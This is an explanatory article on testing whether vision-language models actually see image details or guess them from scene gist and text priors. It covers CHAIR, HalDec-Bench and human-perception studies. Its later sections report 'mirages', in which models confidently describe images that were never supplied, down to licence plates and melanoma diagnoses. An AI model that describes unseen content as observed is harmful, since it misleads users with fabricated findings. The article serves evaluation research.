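# How to tell whether an image-describing model sees a detail or guesses it

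## What it means for a model to see a detail rather than guess it

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text, such as photo captions, answers to questions about scans and documents, and descriptions of scenes. What it writes about a picture can come from the picture's details, from what scenes of that kind usually contain, or from the wording of the question. Researchers use the term "hallucination" for a statement that the image does not support, which is easier to catch than a guess that happens to be true.

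Suppose a model captions a photograph as "a small kitchen with a gas stove, a kettle and a window over the sink", and there is a kettle on the stove. The caption is true, but the kettle may be a guess. Kitchens often contain kettles, people who caption kitchens often mention them, and a model that had detected only a kitchen and a stove could often be right by adding one. If the kettle were removed and the kitchen photographed again, a model that was guessing would write the same caption, which would now be false.

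In *Veridical Hallucination and Prosthetic Vision*, the philosopher Lewis (1980) imagined a blind person with electrodes in the brain and a light meter on the head. Whenever the scene in front is bright enough, the electrodes produce a visual experience of the same landscape. One day the person happens to face a landscape just like it. The scene causes the experience and the experience matches the scene, yet the person does not see it. If the landscape had been different, the experience would not have changed to fit, so the match is "a lucky accident". Similarly, when a model guesses that there is a kettle because the image shows a kitchen, the image causes the caption, but what is on the stove makes no difference to it.

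For Lewis, this dependence comes in degrees. A viewer may discriminate among many alternative scenes or few, and the viewer's experience may match the scene closely or loosely, so a model might register that some vessel stands on the stove and guess that it is a kettle. Lewis also describes a prosthetic eye with a loose wire, which gives real sight whenever the wire makes contact, however seldom that is. A model's average score over a thousand captions therefore does not settle whether it saw this kettle. Lewis was writing about visual experience. For models, the report takes the place of experience, because a report can depend on the kettle, or fail to, whether or not the model is conscious. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (Huang and Wang, 2026) applies a theory of consciousness to these models but does not claim that they are conscious.

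### From patches to words

Most vision-language models share a layout that *Semantic Consistency of Vision Tokens* (2026) describes as three components in a row. First, a vision encoder divides an image of H by W pixels into square patches with sides of p pixels and produces one vector, a list of numbers, for each patch. A photograph 336 pixels square with 14-pixel patches therefore gives (H/p) × (W/p) = 24 × 24 = 576 vectors. A connector, often a small neural network, then converts these vectors into image tokens, which are in the format the language part of the model uses to represent words. Finally, the language decoder, a large language model, takes the image tokens and the words of the prompt and generates its answer one word or word-piece at a time. Each new piece depends on everything before it, including the words the model has already generated.

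*ConvCue* (2026) points out that each of the encoder's vectors corresponds to a place in the image but may also carry context from elsewhere in it, and that the connector may combine several vectors into one. The image token over a kettle can therefore hold the information that the scene is a kitchen as well as, or instead of, the information that there is a spout at that spot.

Developers usually start with an existing vision encoder and language model and join them by training on pairs of images and captions. *LatentLens* (2026) describes this training as minimising a cross-entropy loss over the caption. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next word. The image tokens are masked out of the loss because, as *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) explains, the model has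 to produce text, not images.

This objective rewards predicting likely words, whatever makes them likely. Suppose seven in ten captions that begin "a kitchen with a stove and a" continue with "kettle". A model that has learned only this frequency can give "kettle" a probability of 0.7. Its average loss at that position will then be about 0.61 in natural logarithms, counting all other words as one outcome. Looking at the image could reduce the loss by at most that amount. If 99 in 100 captions continued with "kettle", looking could reduce it by at most 0.06. Training therefore rewards looking, but the reward shrinks as the detail becomes more predictable and a guess becomes more likely to be right.

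*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) traces mirages, confident descriptions of an image that nobody supplied, to the same training objective. The loss never covers missing or unrelated images, and the model answers as if it had filled in the image from the question. Mirages are hard to spot from the wording of the answer. *MIRAGE* (2026) found no noticeable difference between models' visual descriptions with and without an image.

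### Three questions about one kettle

A person can tell whether a detail is in the image by looking at the photograph. The detail is encoded if someone could recover it from the model's internal states for this image. The report depends on the encoded detail if it would have been different had that detail been different. A model has perceptual access to the kettle when its internal states encode the kettle from this image and its report depends on that encoding. *Seeing is not Enough* (2026) makes a similar distinction among wrong answers, between those where the model never extracted the relevant evidence and those where it did but the answer failed to follow from it.

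Five cases cover most of what can happen with the caption.

| Case | On the stove | Encoded? | Does the report depend on the encoding? | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen and reported | A kettle | Yes | Yes | "A kettle" (true) |
| True but guessed | A kettle | Perhaps | No | "A kettle" (true) |
| Encoded but overruled by a prior | A blue kettle | Yes, including the blue | No, as to colour | "A steel kettle" (false) |
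| Misread | A watering can | Its shape, but not what it is | Yes, on the shape | "A kettle" (false) |
| Inserted from gist | Nothing | There is no kettle to encode | No | "A kettle" (false) |

An accuracy score only separates the top two rows from the bottom three. It gives full credit to the guess, and it counts the misread watering can and the invented kettle as the same kind of mistake. But the model that misread the watering can was responding to the object on the stove, so its report would probably change if the object were a saucepan. People make both kinds of error after a brief glance. In *More than words*, Hirschhorn and Mudrik (2024) call an absent but fitting item an "insertion" and a misreading, such as "whale" for a picture of the sky, a "confusion".

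There is good evidence that a model can encode a detail and still have it overruled by a prior, which is what the model would expect from the question's wording or the type of scene, before any evidence about the detail itself. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, gave ten models pictures of objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue banana. Among the seven smaller models, the best favoured the colour in the picture over the usual colour on 96 percent of 493 images, and the worst on 58 percent. Where the usual colour won, the encoding did not seem to be at fault, because a probe (a small classifier trained to read a property from internal states) recovered the picture's colour about as well from the failures as from the successes. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) describes a comparable failure in which a model connected "logitech"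 with "nano receiver", probably because the two often occur together in text, although its deeper layers generally focus on the right part of the image.

A detail counts as encoded only if the model's internal state varies with it, so a state that favours the right answer is not enough evidence by itself. Zhang (2026), in *Encoded but Disconnected*, examined wrong answers to yes/no questions about objects and found that in 68 to 91 percent of them, depending on the model, some middle layer had favoured the right answer. The rate depended heavily on the kind of error. When a model wrongly answered "no", a middle layer favoured "yes" in 95 to 100 percent of cases; when it wrongly answered "yes", a middle layer favoured "no" in fewer than 5 percent. Middle layers that lean towards "yes" whatever the picture shows would produce the same difference.

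A model may also encode a detail without using it in its answer. The direct test is an intervention, which means deliberately changing the model's internal states and checking whether the output changes. Huang and Wang altered models' internal representations of concepts and could redirect the models' answers to questions that required several steps of reasoning, so at least some of what a model encodes does affect its answers.

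### Text, gist and local evidence

Gist is the overall meaning of a scene, such as "kitchen" or "beach", without its particular details. Qianchen, Gallagher and Tsuchiya (2022), in *How much can we differentiate at a brief glance*, use much the same definition for human viewers and describe how someone who saw only the gist would respond. Shown a girl wearing doughnuts instead of headphones, this viewer would deny having seen doughnuts and agree that they had seen headphones. A model that captions from gist should make the same two errors.

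For a question such as "Is there a kettle in this picture?", it helps to write the model's leaning as a sum:

log-odds of "yes" = text + gist + local evidence

The odds are the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no". Their logarithm, the log-odds, is zero when the two answers are equally likely and positive when "yes" is more likely. The text term is what the words alone suggest. In a long caption, these include the model's own earlier words, so "a stove, a sink and a" already makes "kettle" more likely. The gist term is what the type of scene adds, and local evidence is what the model has registered about the kettle itself, or about the empty spot where one might have been. The text and gist terms together make up the prior.

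The division between gist and local evidence follows Torralba and Sinha (2001), in *Contextual Priming for Object Detection*, who were trying to get computers to find cars and people in street scenes. They split the measurements of an image into local ones (L), from around the place where the object might be, and contextual ones (C), from the rest of the picture. With O for the object's presence, Bayes' rule gives

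P(O | L, C) = [P(L | O, C) / P(L | C)] × P(O | C)

The last factor is the expectation from the surroundings, and the ratio in brackets corrects it using the local measurements. Dividing by the same expression for the object's absence and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Applying Bayes' rule again separates what the question's words contribute to the expectation from what the scene contributes. The result is a simplified description of a vision-language model, which need not calculate this way. The terms also interact. For example, a grey blob is better evidence of a kettle on a stove than on a beach.

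To illustrate the sum with invented numbers, suppose the question alone gives odds of 1 to 4 for a kettle (−1.4 in log-odds). The kitchen setting multiplies the odds by 12 (+2.5), giving 3 to 1. A clear view of a kettle then multiplies them by 20 (+3.0), giving 60 to 1. A clear view of a bare stove and counter instead divides them by 30 (−3.4), giving 1 to 10. A model with no local term stays at 3 to 1 in both kitchens, so it answers "yes" both times and is wrong about the kitchen without a kettle.

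Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder than Images*, measured something close to the text term. They asked models to fill the gap in captions such as "Some women are playing __ on the beach", for a picture in which the women play soccer and the men play volleyball. A model given only the words may well choose "volleyball". Their score is the probability of the model's text-only choice divided by the sum of that probability and the probability of the right word. At a score of 0.99, the text makes the wrong word 99 times as likely as the right one, a gap of 4.6 in log-odds that the image has to outweigh. Among items where the models had correctly answered separate questions about what the picture showed, the five models completed 90 to 96 percent of captions correctly at scores of 0.99 or more, against 93 to 98 percent at lower scores. Strong text priors therefore lowered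 accuracy slightly even on these items, and Fang and colleagues find this kind of bias harder to observe in stronger models.

The gist term causes more trouble for a tester, because gist comes from the image. Removing the photograph removes the kitchen along with the kettle. A model that answers "yes" to the photograph and "no" to a black rectangle used the image, but it may have taken only "kitchen" from it. *To See or To Please* (Hong and Quan, 2026) compared nine models' outputs on real and black images. In 18.6 percent of 9,000 pairs of model and question, the models registered the black image while their probabilities for the answer barely moved. In those cases, the models answered from the text. This comparison can't distinguish a guess from gist from seeing the kettle, because blacking out the image changes the answer either way. To isolate the local term, a tester has to keep the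 kitchen and change what is on the stove.

### The objection that people guess too

It may seem unfair to call the model's kettle a guess, because people also rely heavily on expectation and we still say that they see. The idea that perception is partly inference goes back at least to Hermann von Helmholtz in the nineteenth century, and *Combined expectancies* cites him and the psychologist Richard Gregory for the view that prior beliefs help to determine what people perceive. Experiments strongly support this view. According to *Learning what to expect (in visual perception)*, expectations make people faster and more accurate at detecting things and also change how things look, most of all when the input is ambiguous. *How context changes the neural basis of perception and language* describes objects that nobody could recognise in isolation but that were easy to recognise in their usual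 scene. In *Filling-In and Suppression of Visual Perception from Context*, Zhaoping and Jingling (2008) asked observers whether a bar was present at the centre of a display when it was very faint or absent. Faint surrounding bars that grouped well with it biased observers towards reporting one.

A model can rely on prior expectations and still see a detail, as long as local evidence can change its answer. Torralba and Sinha give an example from human vision. People describe an upright dark shape in a blurred street scene as a pedestrian, but when the picture is sharp, they recognise it as a car turned through 90 degrees. Context decided their answer only while the local evidence was poor. A model that still reported a pedestrian in the sharp picture, because streets have pedestrians, would be guessing.

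The human findings are evidence against taking the sum too literally. *How context changes the neural basis of perception and language* reports that additive, parallel processing of object and scene could not explain the brain's response to a degraded object in its scene. *Causal neural mechanisms of context-based object recognition* finds distinct mechanisms for local features and scene context, with context helping to disambiguate the object within the visual cortex itself. Expectation therefore affects how people process the local evidence itself, and something similar may be true of models, whose image tokens mix local evidence with context from the start. This makes it hard to say how much of a report is due to the object and how much to the scene. But a tester can still hold the scene fixed, change the object and check whether the report changes to match. In the invented kitchen, gist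 adds 2.5 to the log-odds of "yes", a large part of the total, but replacing the bare stove with a kettle moves them by 6.4 and reverses the answer. A model with those numbers has seen the kettle, even though the scene also contributed substantially to its answer.

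## Scoring free descriptions and sorting their errors

The simplest test of a description requires only the picture and the text. A tester splits the description into single claims, checks each one against the image and sorts the false ones by type of error. The caption "a small kitchen with a gas stove, a kettle and a window over the sink" contains eight claims: the room is a kitchen, it is small, it has a stove, the stove burns gas, there is a kettle, there is a window, there is a sink, and the window is over the sink. The tester marks each claim true, false or impossible to tell. The last verdict is needed because a photograph may not show, for example, what fuel a stove burns.

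Psychologists have also had to score people's free descriptions of pictures. Maestri, Odel and Hegdé (2014), in *Semantic descriptor ranking*, showed people photographs for 50 or 17 milliseconds and recorded their spoken descriptions. Evaluators had already listed what each photograph contained. They gave 10 points for each listed item the viewer named, more if the viewer's term was more specific ("golden retriever" for "dog"), and nothing for an item the viewer left out.

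Two of their scoring rules bear on guessing. A viewer who said "green grass" or "blue sky" earned nothing extra for the colour, because the noun already suggests it, but "brown grass" earned a bonus. This correction for expectation is crude because it relies on the evaluators' sense of what is usual, but few later caption-scoring schemes have anything like it. The other rule deducted one point both for naming an absent object and for misidentifying a present one, such as calling a tree a building, so the total doesn't distinguish insertions from misreadings.

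### Words that other viewers share

Scoring of this kind needs an answer key, and whoever writes the key decides which details count. In *What can we experience and report on a rapidly presented image?*, Chuyin, Koh and colleagues (2024) tried to do without one, using a measure they first published in 2022. They analysed responses from 600 people who saw photographs online for 67, 133 or 267 milliseconds. Five masks, images made of scrambled patches, followed each photograph to cut short further processing. The viewer then typed five words and rated confidence in each from 1 ("don't know") to 5 ("very confident"). Nobody saw the same picture twice or knew what kind to expect.

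The measure is called intersubjective agreement. A word scores high for a picture if other viewers also used it for that picture and seldom used it for the others in the 420-image set. Chuyin and colleagues give the example of a photograph of the Eiffel Tower that ten people saw for 67 milliseconds. One viewer wrote "eiffel-tower", as did five of the other nine (56 percent), and nobody wrote it for any of the remaining 419 images.

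The next step turns these counts into a curve. The threshold for a picture to pass starts at all nine other viewers having used the word, then drops one viewer at a time to zero. At each threshold, the curve plots whether the target picture passes (0 or 1) against the share of other pictures that pass. For "eiffel-tower", the target passes once the threshold drops to five viewers, and no other picture passes until the threshold reaches zero, when they all do. The curve therefore goes straight up from (0, 0) to (0, 1) and then across to (1, 1), and the area under it is 1, the highest possible. The word's final score is the average of this area over all the viewers who wrote it.

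With a single target picture, the area has a simpler equivalent:

score = share of other pictures for which fewer viewers used the word + half the share for which equally many did

"Grass" scored 0.84 for the same photograph. Roughly, this means viewers used it more often for this picture than for 84 percent of the others, with ties counting half. A word that viewers used equally often for every picture would score 0.5.

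A word can easily reach the formula's maximum of 1. "Eiffel-tower" would still have scored 1 if only one other viewer had written it, because one is more than none. Words that only one person wrote for a picture get no score, and these were about three quarters of the distinct responses (30,954 of 41,170).

Scores were very high, with an average of 0.90 and a median of 0.96 when Chuyin and colleagues pooled the three durations. The top-scoring words included "apron", "speedboat" and "life-vest". Confidence rose slightly with the score (correlation 0.16 at 67 milliseconds). Separate groups who saw nearly identical photographs also wrote very similar words. The team concluded that people consciously see and can report specific details after a brief glance, not only the gist.

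But gist can be specific to a picture too. Suppose that only one of the 420 photographs shows a kitchen, and that three of its ten viewers write "kettle" after recognizing only that the scene is a kitchen. If nobody writes "kettle" for any other photograph, the word scores 1, whether or not the picture contains a kettle.

### What happened when the pictures got worse

Hirschhorn and Mudrik tested whether intersubjective agreement falls when a picture loses detail or colour, as it should if the measure reflects the richness of perception. They showed intact, blurred and greyscale versions of the photographs for 67 milliseconds, each to a separate group of about 200 people. They then repeated all three experiments with preregistered plans.

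| Version | Viewers, first study | Mean score, first study | Viewers, preregistered study | Mean score, preregistered study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 209 | 0.959 | 206 | 0.964 |
| Blurred | 214 | 0.957 | 212 | 0.950 |
| Greyscale | 203 | 0.964 | 211 | 0.967 |

Removing the colour raised the score slightly in the first study and did not lower it in the second, which was preregistered. Blurring made no detectable difference in the first study and lowered the score by 0.014 in the second, a statistically significant but tiny drop. The blur was easy to notice. When 20 people saw both versions side by side, they picked the intact one as richer 74.5 percent of the time. Another 20 rated single pictures from 0 to 1, and gave intact ones 0.50 on average and blurred ones 0.25.

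The way the score saturates probably explains part of this result. Agreement can drop from five other viewers to one while the score stays at 1, and when it drops to none, the word no longer counts toward the average. In each study, Hirschhorn and Mudrik's correlations used about 2,600 scored words for the intact pictures and about 2,000 for the blurred ones. Blurring therefore left viewers with roughly a fifth fewer words in common, which the average score doesn't reflect.

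They also found that rarer English words scored higher, with correlations between word frequency and score of −0.33 to −0.47 across the six experiments. They take this as a sign that the measure reflects vocabulary more than perception. This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because names for particular objects are rarer than words like "sky", so viewers who really had seen an apron would produce the same pattern. The stronger evidence against the measure is that its positive correlation with confidence did not reappear in any of the six experiments, nor in a further one in which 232 people followed the original instructions exactly.

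The most useful part of the study for model testers is its check of the words against the pictures. Hirschhorn and Mudrik reviewed the scored words together and sorted those that described nothing in the image into four types. The table gives viewers' average confidence in each type, on the five-point scale.

| Type of word | Example | Confidence, first study | Confidence, preregistered study |
|---|---|---|---|
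| Existing | An item in the picture | 4.15 | 4.15 |
| Conceptual | "Cute", "boring" | 4.01 | 4.00 |
| Insertion | "Book", in a scene that suits books but has none | 3.69 | 3.70 |
| Confusion (misreading) | "Whale", for a picture of the sky | 3.51 | 3.56 |
| Unrelated | A word with no connection to the picture | 3.48 | 3.05 |

Between 24 and 30 percent of the scored words described nothing in the picture. Many of these were conceptual, and insertions made up 4 to 7 percent of all scored words. That range is probably low, because the two researchers gave viewers the benefit of the doubt, accepting "sunny", for instance, for a picture with no visible sun.

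A word was scored only if at least two viewers reported it, so each of these insertions came from at least two people who independently reported the same absent thing. Either they guessed it from the scene, or the scene made them seem to see it. Hirschhorn and Mudrik lean towards guessing, because people who were reporting what they experienced should have been as confident about absent items as about real ones. They accept that their data can't settle the question, and a false impression might also be fainter than a true one. The distinction matters little for testing whether a report depends on the detail, because in both cases the horse or the book was absent and couldn't have affected the report.

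*Intersubjective Agreement (IA) reduces friction between report and visual experience*, a reply from the team behind the measure, describes the experiments as only partial replications because their method differed. It stresses that the measure is meant to capture how specific a word is, not how rich an experience is. It also objects to rejecting people's reports of their experience because they don't match what the researcher expects. That objection is reasonable in the study of consciousness, where a false perception is still an experience, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether there is a kettle. The reply adds that five words are enough to pick out the right picture far more often than chance. Words guessed from the gist could also do this, since "kettle" and "sink" distinguish a kitchen from a beach whether or not anyone saw them.

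Therefore, even if many viewers use the same specific word, this does not prove that any of them saw the item. The same is true when several models, or several captions from one model, agree on a detail. Models that learned from similar captions are likely to have similar priors, and tend to make the same guesses.

### Invented objects in model captions

Research on image captioning took the opposite route from Chuyin and colleagues and relied on answer keys. The standard measure is CHAIR, short for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance, which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced in 2018. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, give its two forms:

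CHAIR-I = objects mentioned but absent ÷ all objects mentioned

CHAIR-S = captions with at least one absent object ÷ all captions

If ten captions mention 40 objects in total, and three of those objects, spread over two captions, are not in the images, CHAIR-I is 3/40 (7.5 percent) and CHAIR-S is 2/10 (20 percent).

Both scores depend heavily on how much the model writes. Li and colleagues gave five models of the time two nearly equivalent instructions, "Generate a short caption of the image" and "Provide a brief description of the given image". With the second, LLaVA's captions were about 40 percent longer, and the share containing an invented object rose from 32.7 to 62.7 percent. LLaVA did slightly better than MultiModal-GPT on CHAIR-I with the first instruction and slightly worse with the second.

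Results can differ even more between studies. In Li and colleagues' tests, InstructBLIP wrote captions of about eight words and had a CHAIR-S below 4 percent. *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Cui and colleagues, 2023) reports 40 percent for InstructBLIP on pictures from the same collection, probably because its descriptions were longer. Neither CHAIR score penalises omissions, so a model can score well by naming only the most obvious object. A tester should compare models at similar caption lengths and also record how many of the objects present each one mentions.

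The more lasting result of this early work is that models tended to invent objects that were common in the picture collection or that often appeared alongside objects in the picture. Li and colleagues used pictures from MSCOCO, a collection whose annotators marked 80 kinds of object. The ten most common kinds made up an average of 42 to 55 percent of the invented objects per picture, depending on which of the four models they analysed. If models invented all 80 kinds equally often, ten kinds would make up only about an eighth. In pictures that contained a dining table, 56 to 66 percent of the invented objects were among the ten kinds that most often appear alongside dining tables.

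We would expect this if models fill in scenes from their priors, but it doesn't show that all these errors were insertions. A model that can't make out a blurred shape may well name a common object, and that misreading would affect the counts in the same way.

Zhou and colleagues also studied co-occurrence and two other features of invented objects. Their co-occurrence score pairs each invented object with every other object in the caption. For each pair, it divides the number of captions that mention both objects by the number that mention the first plus the number that mention the second. If 100 captions mention a stove, 80 mention a kettle and 60 mention both, the pair adds 60/(100 + 80), or 0.33, to the score. Captions with invented objects had higher scores, but the formula as defined sums only over invented objects, and a caption without any would score zero. So the counts by Li and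 colleagues are better evidence.

The other two features are uncertainty and position. Uncertainty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the object's name, and position is how far through the caption the name appears. Invented objects tended to have high uncertainty and to appear late. Zhou and colleagues suggest that captions start out faithful to the image and become less so as earlier mistakes affect later words. If so, the text term in the previous section's sum would grow as the caption gets longer. A simpler explanation is that captions often begin with the main subject and end with small background objects, which are harder to see.

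Zhou and colleagues used the three features to train a second model to revise captions. They added objects to its training captions that often co-occur with the real ones, and replaced uncertain objects and those mentioned late with a placeholder so that the model had to reconsider them. Revision reduced the share of MiniGPT-4's captions that contained an invented object from 26.8 to 19.7 percent. When any one of the three features was left out, the share was between 21.2 and 22.6 percent, so each feature seems to add some information that the other two don't.

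### Error rates of more recent models

CHAIR covers only objects, and the models in those studies are long out of date. For *HalDec-Bench*, Saito, Shinoda and colleagues (2026) had people check whole captions sentence by sentence for errors of every kind. Ten models described photographs in detail, and annotators marked each sentence correct, incorrect or unknown. "Unknown" covered objects too small to recognise and claims about things like smell or wind, and the results exclude those sentences. The table shows six of the ten models.

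| Model | Released | Judged sentences per caption | Sentences with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 4.5 | 6.5% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | November 2025 | 5.0 | 7.6% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 6.4 | 8.2% |
| CogVLM | June 2024 | 3.7 | 8.5% |
| Llama-4 Scout | April 2025 | 7.4 | 14.8% |
| ShareGPT captioner | November 2023 | 8.8 | 26.6% |

Even the newest of these models are about a year old, so the best current systems may do better. The gap between GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro is too small to rank them, at about one and a half standard errors with a little over 2,000 sentences from each. Some of the models' instructions were to include only what was clearly visible or certain, which may have lowered the rates.

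GPT-4o and CogVLM have almost the same error rate per sentence, but GPT-4o wrote longer captions, so it made about 0.5 wrong sentences per caption against CogVLM's 0.3. A sentence counts as wrong if any part of it is wrong. If a typical GPT-5 sentence makes four claims and their errors are independent, a 6.5 percent error rate per sentence corresponds to only about 1.7 percent per claim. These figures can't be compared directly with CHAIR scores, which leave out wrong colours, numbers and positions.

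The errors were most frequent in the second to fourth sentences, rarest in the first and less frequent again after the sixth, whereas Zhou and colleagues had found them concentrated towards the end. Saito and colleagues attribute this pattern to what the sentences are about. The first tends to give an overview and the last few tend to be general remarks, while the details come in between. This favours the more mundane explanation of the earlier finding, at least for these models, although the two studies counted different things.

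Saito and colleagues also found a sign that many of the errors come from priors. They paired each sentence with a randomly chosen picture, so that the image could contribute little, and measured the probability Llama-4 assigned to the sentence. On average, the wrong sentences were more probable than the correct ones, so the errors tended toward what people usually write.

### Insertions and misreadings

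It would be useful to know how many of a model's errors are misreadings and how many are insertions, since only a misreading responds to something in the picture.

HalDec-Bench comes close to measuring the split between misreadings and insertions. Its annotators sorted errors into types, including "object" errors, such as calling a dog a cat, which are roughly misreadings, and "illusion" errors, which describe something that isn't in the picture and are roughly insertions. For many of the models, though, the largest group was attribute errors, such as a wrong colour, texture or action. A tester who looks only for invented objects will therefore miss much of what recent models get wrong.

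The two categories also don't match the human ones exactly. "Illusion" applies whether or not the absent thing suits the scene, and it doesn't specify why the model mentioned it. In one of Saito and colleagues' examples, Llama-4 described a woman in a boxing ring and added that another pair of gloves was visible in the foreground, out of focus. The annotators labelled this an illusion. The model may have guessed the gloves because they suit a boxing ring, or it may have misread a blurred shape at the bottom of the photograph, if there was one.

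A tester can get closer by asking separately whether each invented item fits the scene and whether anything in the picture looks like it.

| Report | Picture | Fits the scene? | Resembles something there? | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A kettle" | Kitchen with a bare stove | Yes | No | Insertion |
| "A whale" | Sky | No | Yes | Misreading |
| "A kettle" | Kitchen with a watering can on the stove | Yes | Yes | Undecided |
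| "A piano" | Kitchen with nothing like a piano | No | No | Unrelated |

Cases in the undecided row are probably common, because the things that people and models mistake for kettles are often in kitchens. Hirschhorn and Mudrik define an insertion as an absent item that fits the gist, and a confusion as a word that doesn't fit it. A kettle reported in place of the watering can would therefore count as an insertion, even if the viewer had looked straight at the can and misread it, so their 4 to 7 percent may include some misreadings. Sorting captions can't resolve such cases, so someone has to remove the watering can from the image and check whether the model still reports a kettle.

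### Faulty answer keys and unreliable checkers

All of these rates depend on a correct answer key. CHAIR counts an object as invented if a model mentions it but the annotators overlooked it. Suppose a model names 100 objects, 95 of which are in the pictures, and the annotators missed 4 percent of those 95. The measured rate of invented objects is then 8.8 percent instead of 5. This error most inflates the rates of models that notice small things, because annotators are most likely to miss those.

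A limited list of objects causes the opposite problem. Zhou and colleagues point out that automatic scoring with 80 kinds of object can't cover everything in a picture. Kettles and windows are not on the MSCOCO list, so CHAIR on that collection would ignore an invented kettle or window. The scoring program also has to match the caption's words to the names on the list, and Li and colleagues warn that the hand-written rules for this can misclassify what newer models write.

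Careful human checking helps, but small labeling errors matter more as models improve. Saito and colleagues rechecked 539 of their annotated sentences and found 97 percent of the labels correct. If the same held for GPT-5's captions, the 3 percent of sentences labeled incorrectly would be almost half the size of its measured error rate of about 6.5 percent. The true rate could be as low as 3.5 percent if those sentences were all correct but marked wrong, or as high as 9.5 percent if they all contained errors that the annotators missed.

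Saito and colleagues tested whether models can do the checking. They had 21 models score how well a sentence matched its picture, from 0 to 100, and summarised the results with the area under the curve, which here is the chance that a checker gives a correct sentence a higher score than a wrong one. Random scoring would get 50 percent. The best checker, Gemini-3-Pro, averaged 79.8 percent, but it got only 54.2 percent on its own captions, and no checker got more than 62.2 percent on those captions. Checkers generally scored too leniently on sentences they had written themselves and on those from the start of a caption, and they were poor at detecting wrong numbers and directions. Automatic checking is therefore least reliable for the best captioners, whose errors are fewer and subtler, so people still have to check those models' captions against the pictures.

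### True guesses

Even with a perfect answer key, a correct guess gets full credit, and insertions include only the wrong guesses. Hirschhorn and Mudrik make this point about their human viewers, who probably guessed some of their correct words from the gist.

How many true guesses lie behind each insertion depends on how good the guesses are. If a share g of all guesses turn out to be right, then

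true guesses = insertions × g ÷ (1 − g)

A description with five insertions per 100 words, which is within the range for human viewers, would have about 12 words of true guesses per 100 if seven in ten guesses were right, and 45 if nine in ten were. The figure for Hirschhorn and Mudrik's viewers could have been between 12 and 45 or outside that range, because nobody measured what share of their guesses were right.

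This also means that a falling hallucination rate is ambiguous. The model may be seeing more, or it may still be guessing but with better priors. Ordinary photographs tend to hide such guessing because they usually contain the expected objects. A tester can expose more of it by choosing pictures in which those objects are often missing. If only half of the kitchens have a kettle, a model that always guesses one will be wrong half the time, so each insertion will correspond to about one correct guess.

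## Asking the same questions without the image

To find out how well a model could do by guessing alone, a tester can ask it the same questions without the picture. This leaves only the text term of the earlier sum. If the model still answers that there is a kettle on the stove, the wording of the question was enough to produce that answer.

The tester asks each question once with its image and once without, keeps the rest of the prompt the same, and scores both sets of answers with the same key. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), a Polish-language test of vision-language models, does this and adds the opposite control, in which the model gets the image but not the question. In that control, the model still gets the options on multiple-choice items, because language models can sometimes pick the right one without knowing the question.

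The tester also has to decide what to tell the model. In mirage mode, the tester leaves out the image without saying so, and the prompt may still refer to it. In guess mode, the tester tells the model that the image is missing and asks for a best guess. Some testers replace the image with a black rectangle or an unrelated photograph. In every version, the tester should record whether the model points out the problem and whether its answer is right.

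### Confident descriptions of nothing

The term "mirage" comes from *MIRAGE*, which Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues published in March 2026. They wrote 200 open-ended questions about images that don't exist, ten in each of 20 categories ranging from chest X-rays to licence plates, and named the set Phantom-0. They gave the model each question exactly as written, for example "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" GPT-5 judged whether the response mentioned the missing image or expressed any uncertainty. The mirage rate is the share of responses that did neither.

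All the models had average mirage rates above 60 percent, including GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Course notes from the University of Virginia give rates of 81 percent for GPT-5.1, 86 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 90.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Asadi and colleagues then added a common type of evaluation instruction, to base statements on the visual evidence, most models' rates rose to between 90 and 100 percent. Models in ordinary chat interfaces detected the missing image more often, but adding the line "Number of attachments: 1" brought the mirages back.

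The descriptions were very specific. Gemini-3-Pro reported a Texas licence plate number and counted exactly 98 people in a crowd. When asked what tissue a slide showed, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, each citing the microscopic features expected of that tissue.

Asking the same question many times without the image shows a model's text prior. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini-3-Pro 200 times for a description and diagnosis of each of five kinds of medical image, with a prompt that falsely listed one attachment. "Normal" and no diagnosis at all were among the most common answers, but diseases together clearly outnumbered them. Heart attacks that need immediate treatment, melanoma and carcinoma all came up often. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* suggests, plausibly, that this is because images tend to enter training data when they show something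 noteworthy. If so, the model's prior reflects the scans that people publish and ask about, which show disease more often than the scans that hospitals take. Outside testing, a user whose photograph of a mole fails to upload could still receive a diagnosis of melanoma.

Mirage rates depend on the judge. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues ran the same judging instructions on a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, and compared its verdicts with human labels for 420 responses. The judge caught 96 percent of the responses that people considered mirages, but people agreed with only 48 percent of the mirages it reported. Some of the disagreement came from responses about an unrelated image. Phantom-0 doesn't include such cases, so its rates are probably less inflated, though they may still be somewhat high. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues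 (2026) found mirage rates of 57.3 to 75.0 percent for 14 models on 19,004 samples from ten subject areas.

### Noticing a missing image is a separate skill

Ahmed and colleagues trained models to decline to answer when the image was missing, and found that a model can learn to notice missing images without getting any better at reading the ones it has. A high mirage rate therefore does not necessarily mean that a model ignores images in general. The researchers asked each question with its own image, a black image, a wrong image from the same subject area and a wrong image from another area. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over four training runs.

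| Result | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Mirages on black images | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Mirages on wrong images, same area | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Mirages on wrong images, another area | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrongly declined to answer with the right image | 2.6% | 14.8% |

After training, the model produced almost no mirages on black images and read real pictures about as well as before. Its accuracy with the right image was 47.0 percent before training and between 45.7 and 52.6 percent after, depending on the run.

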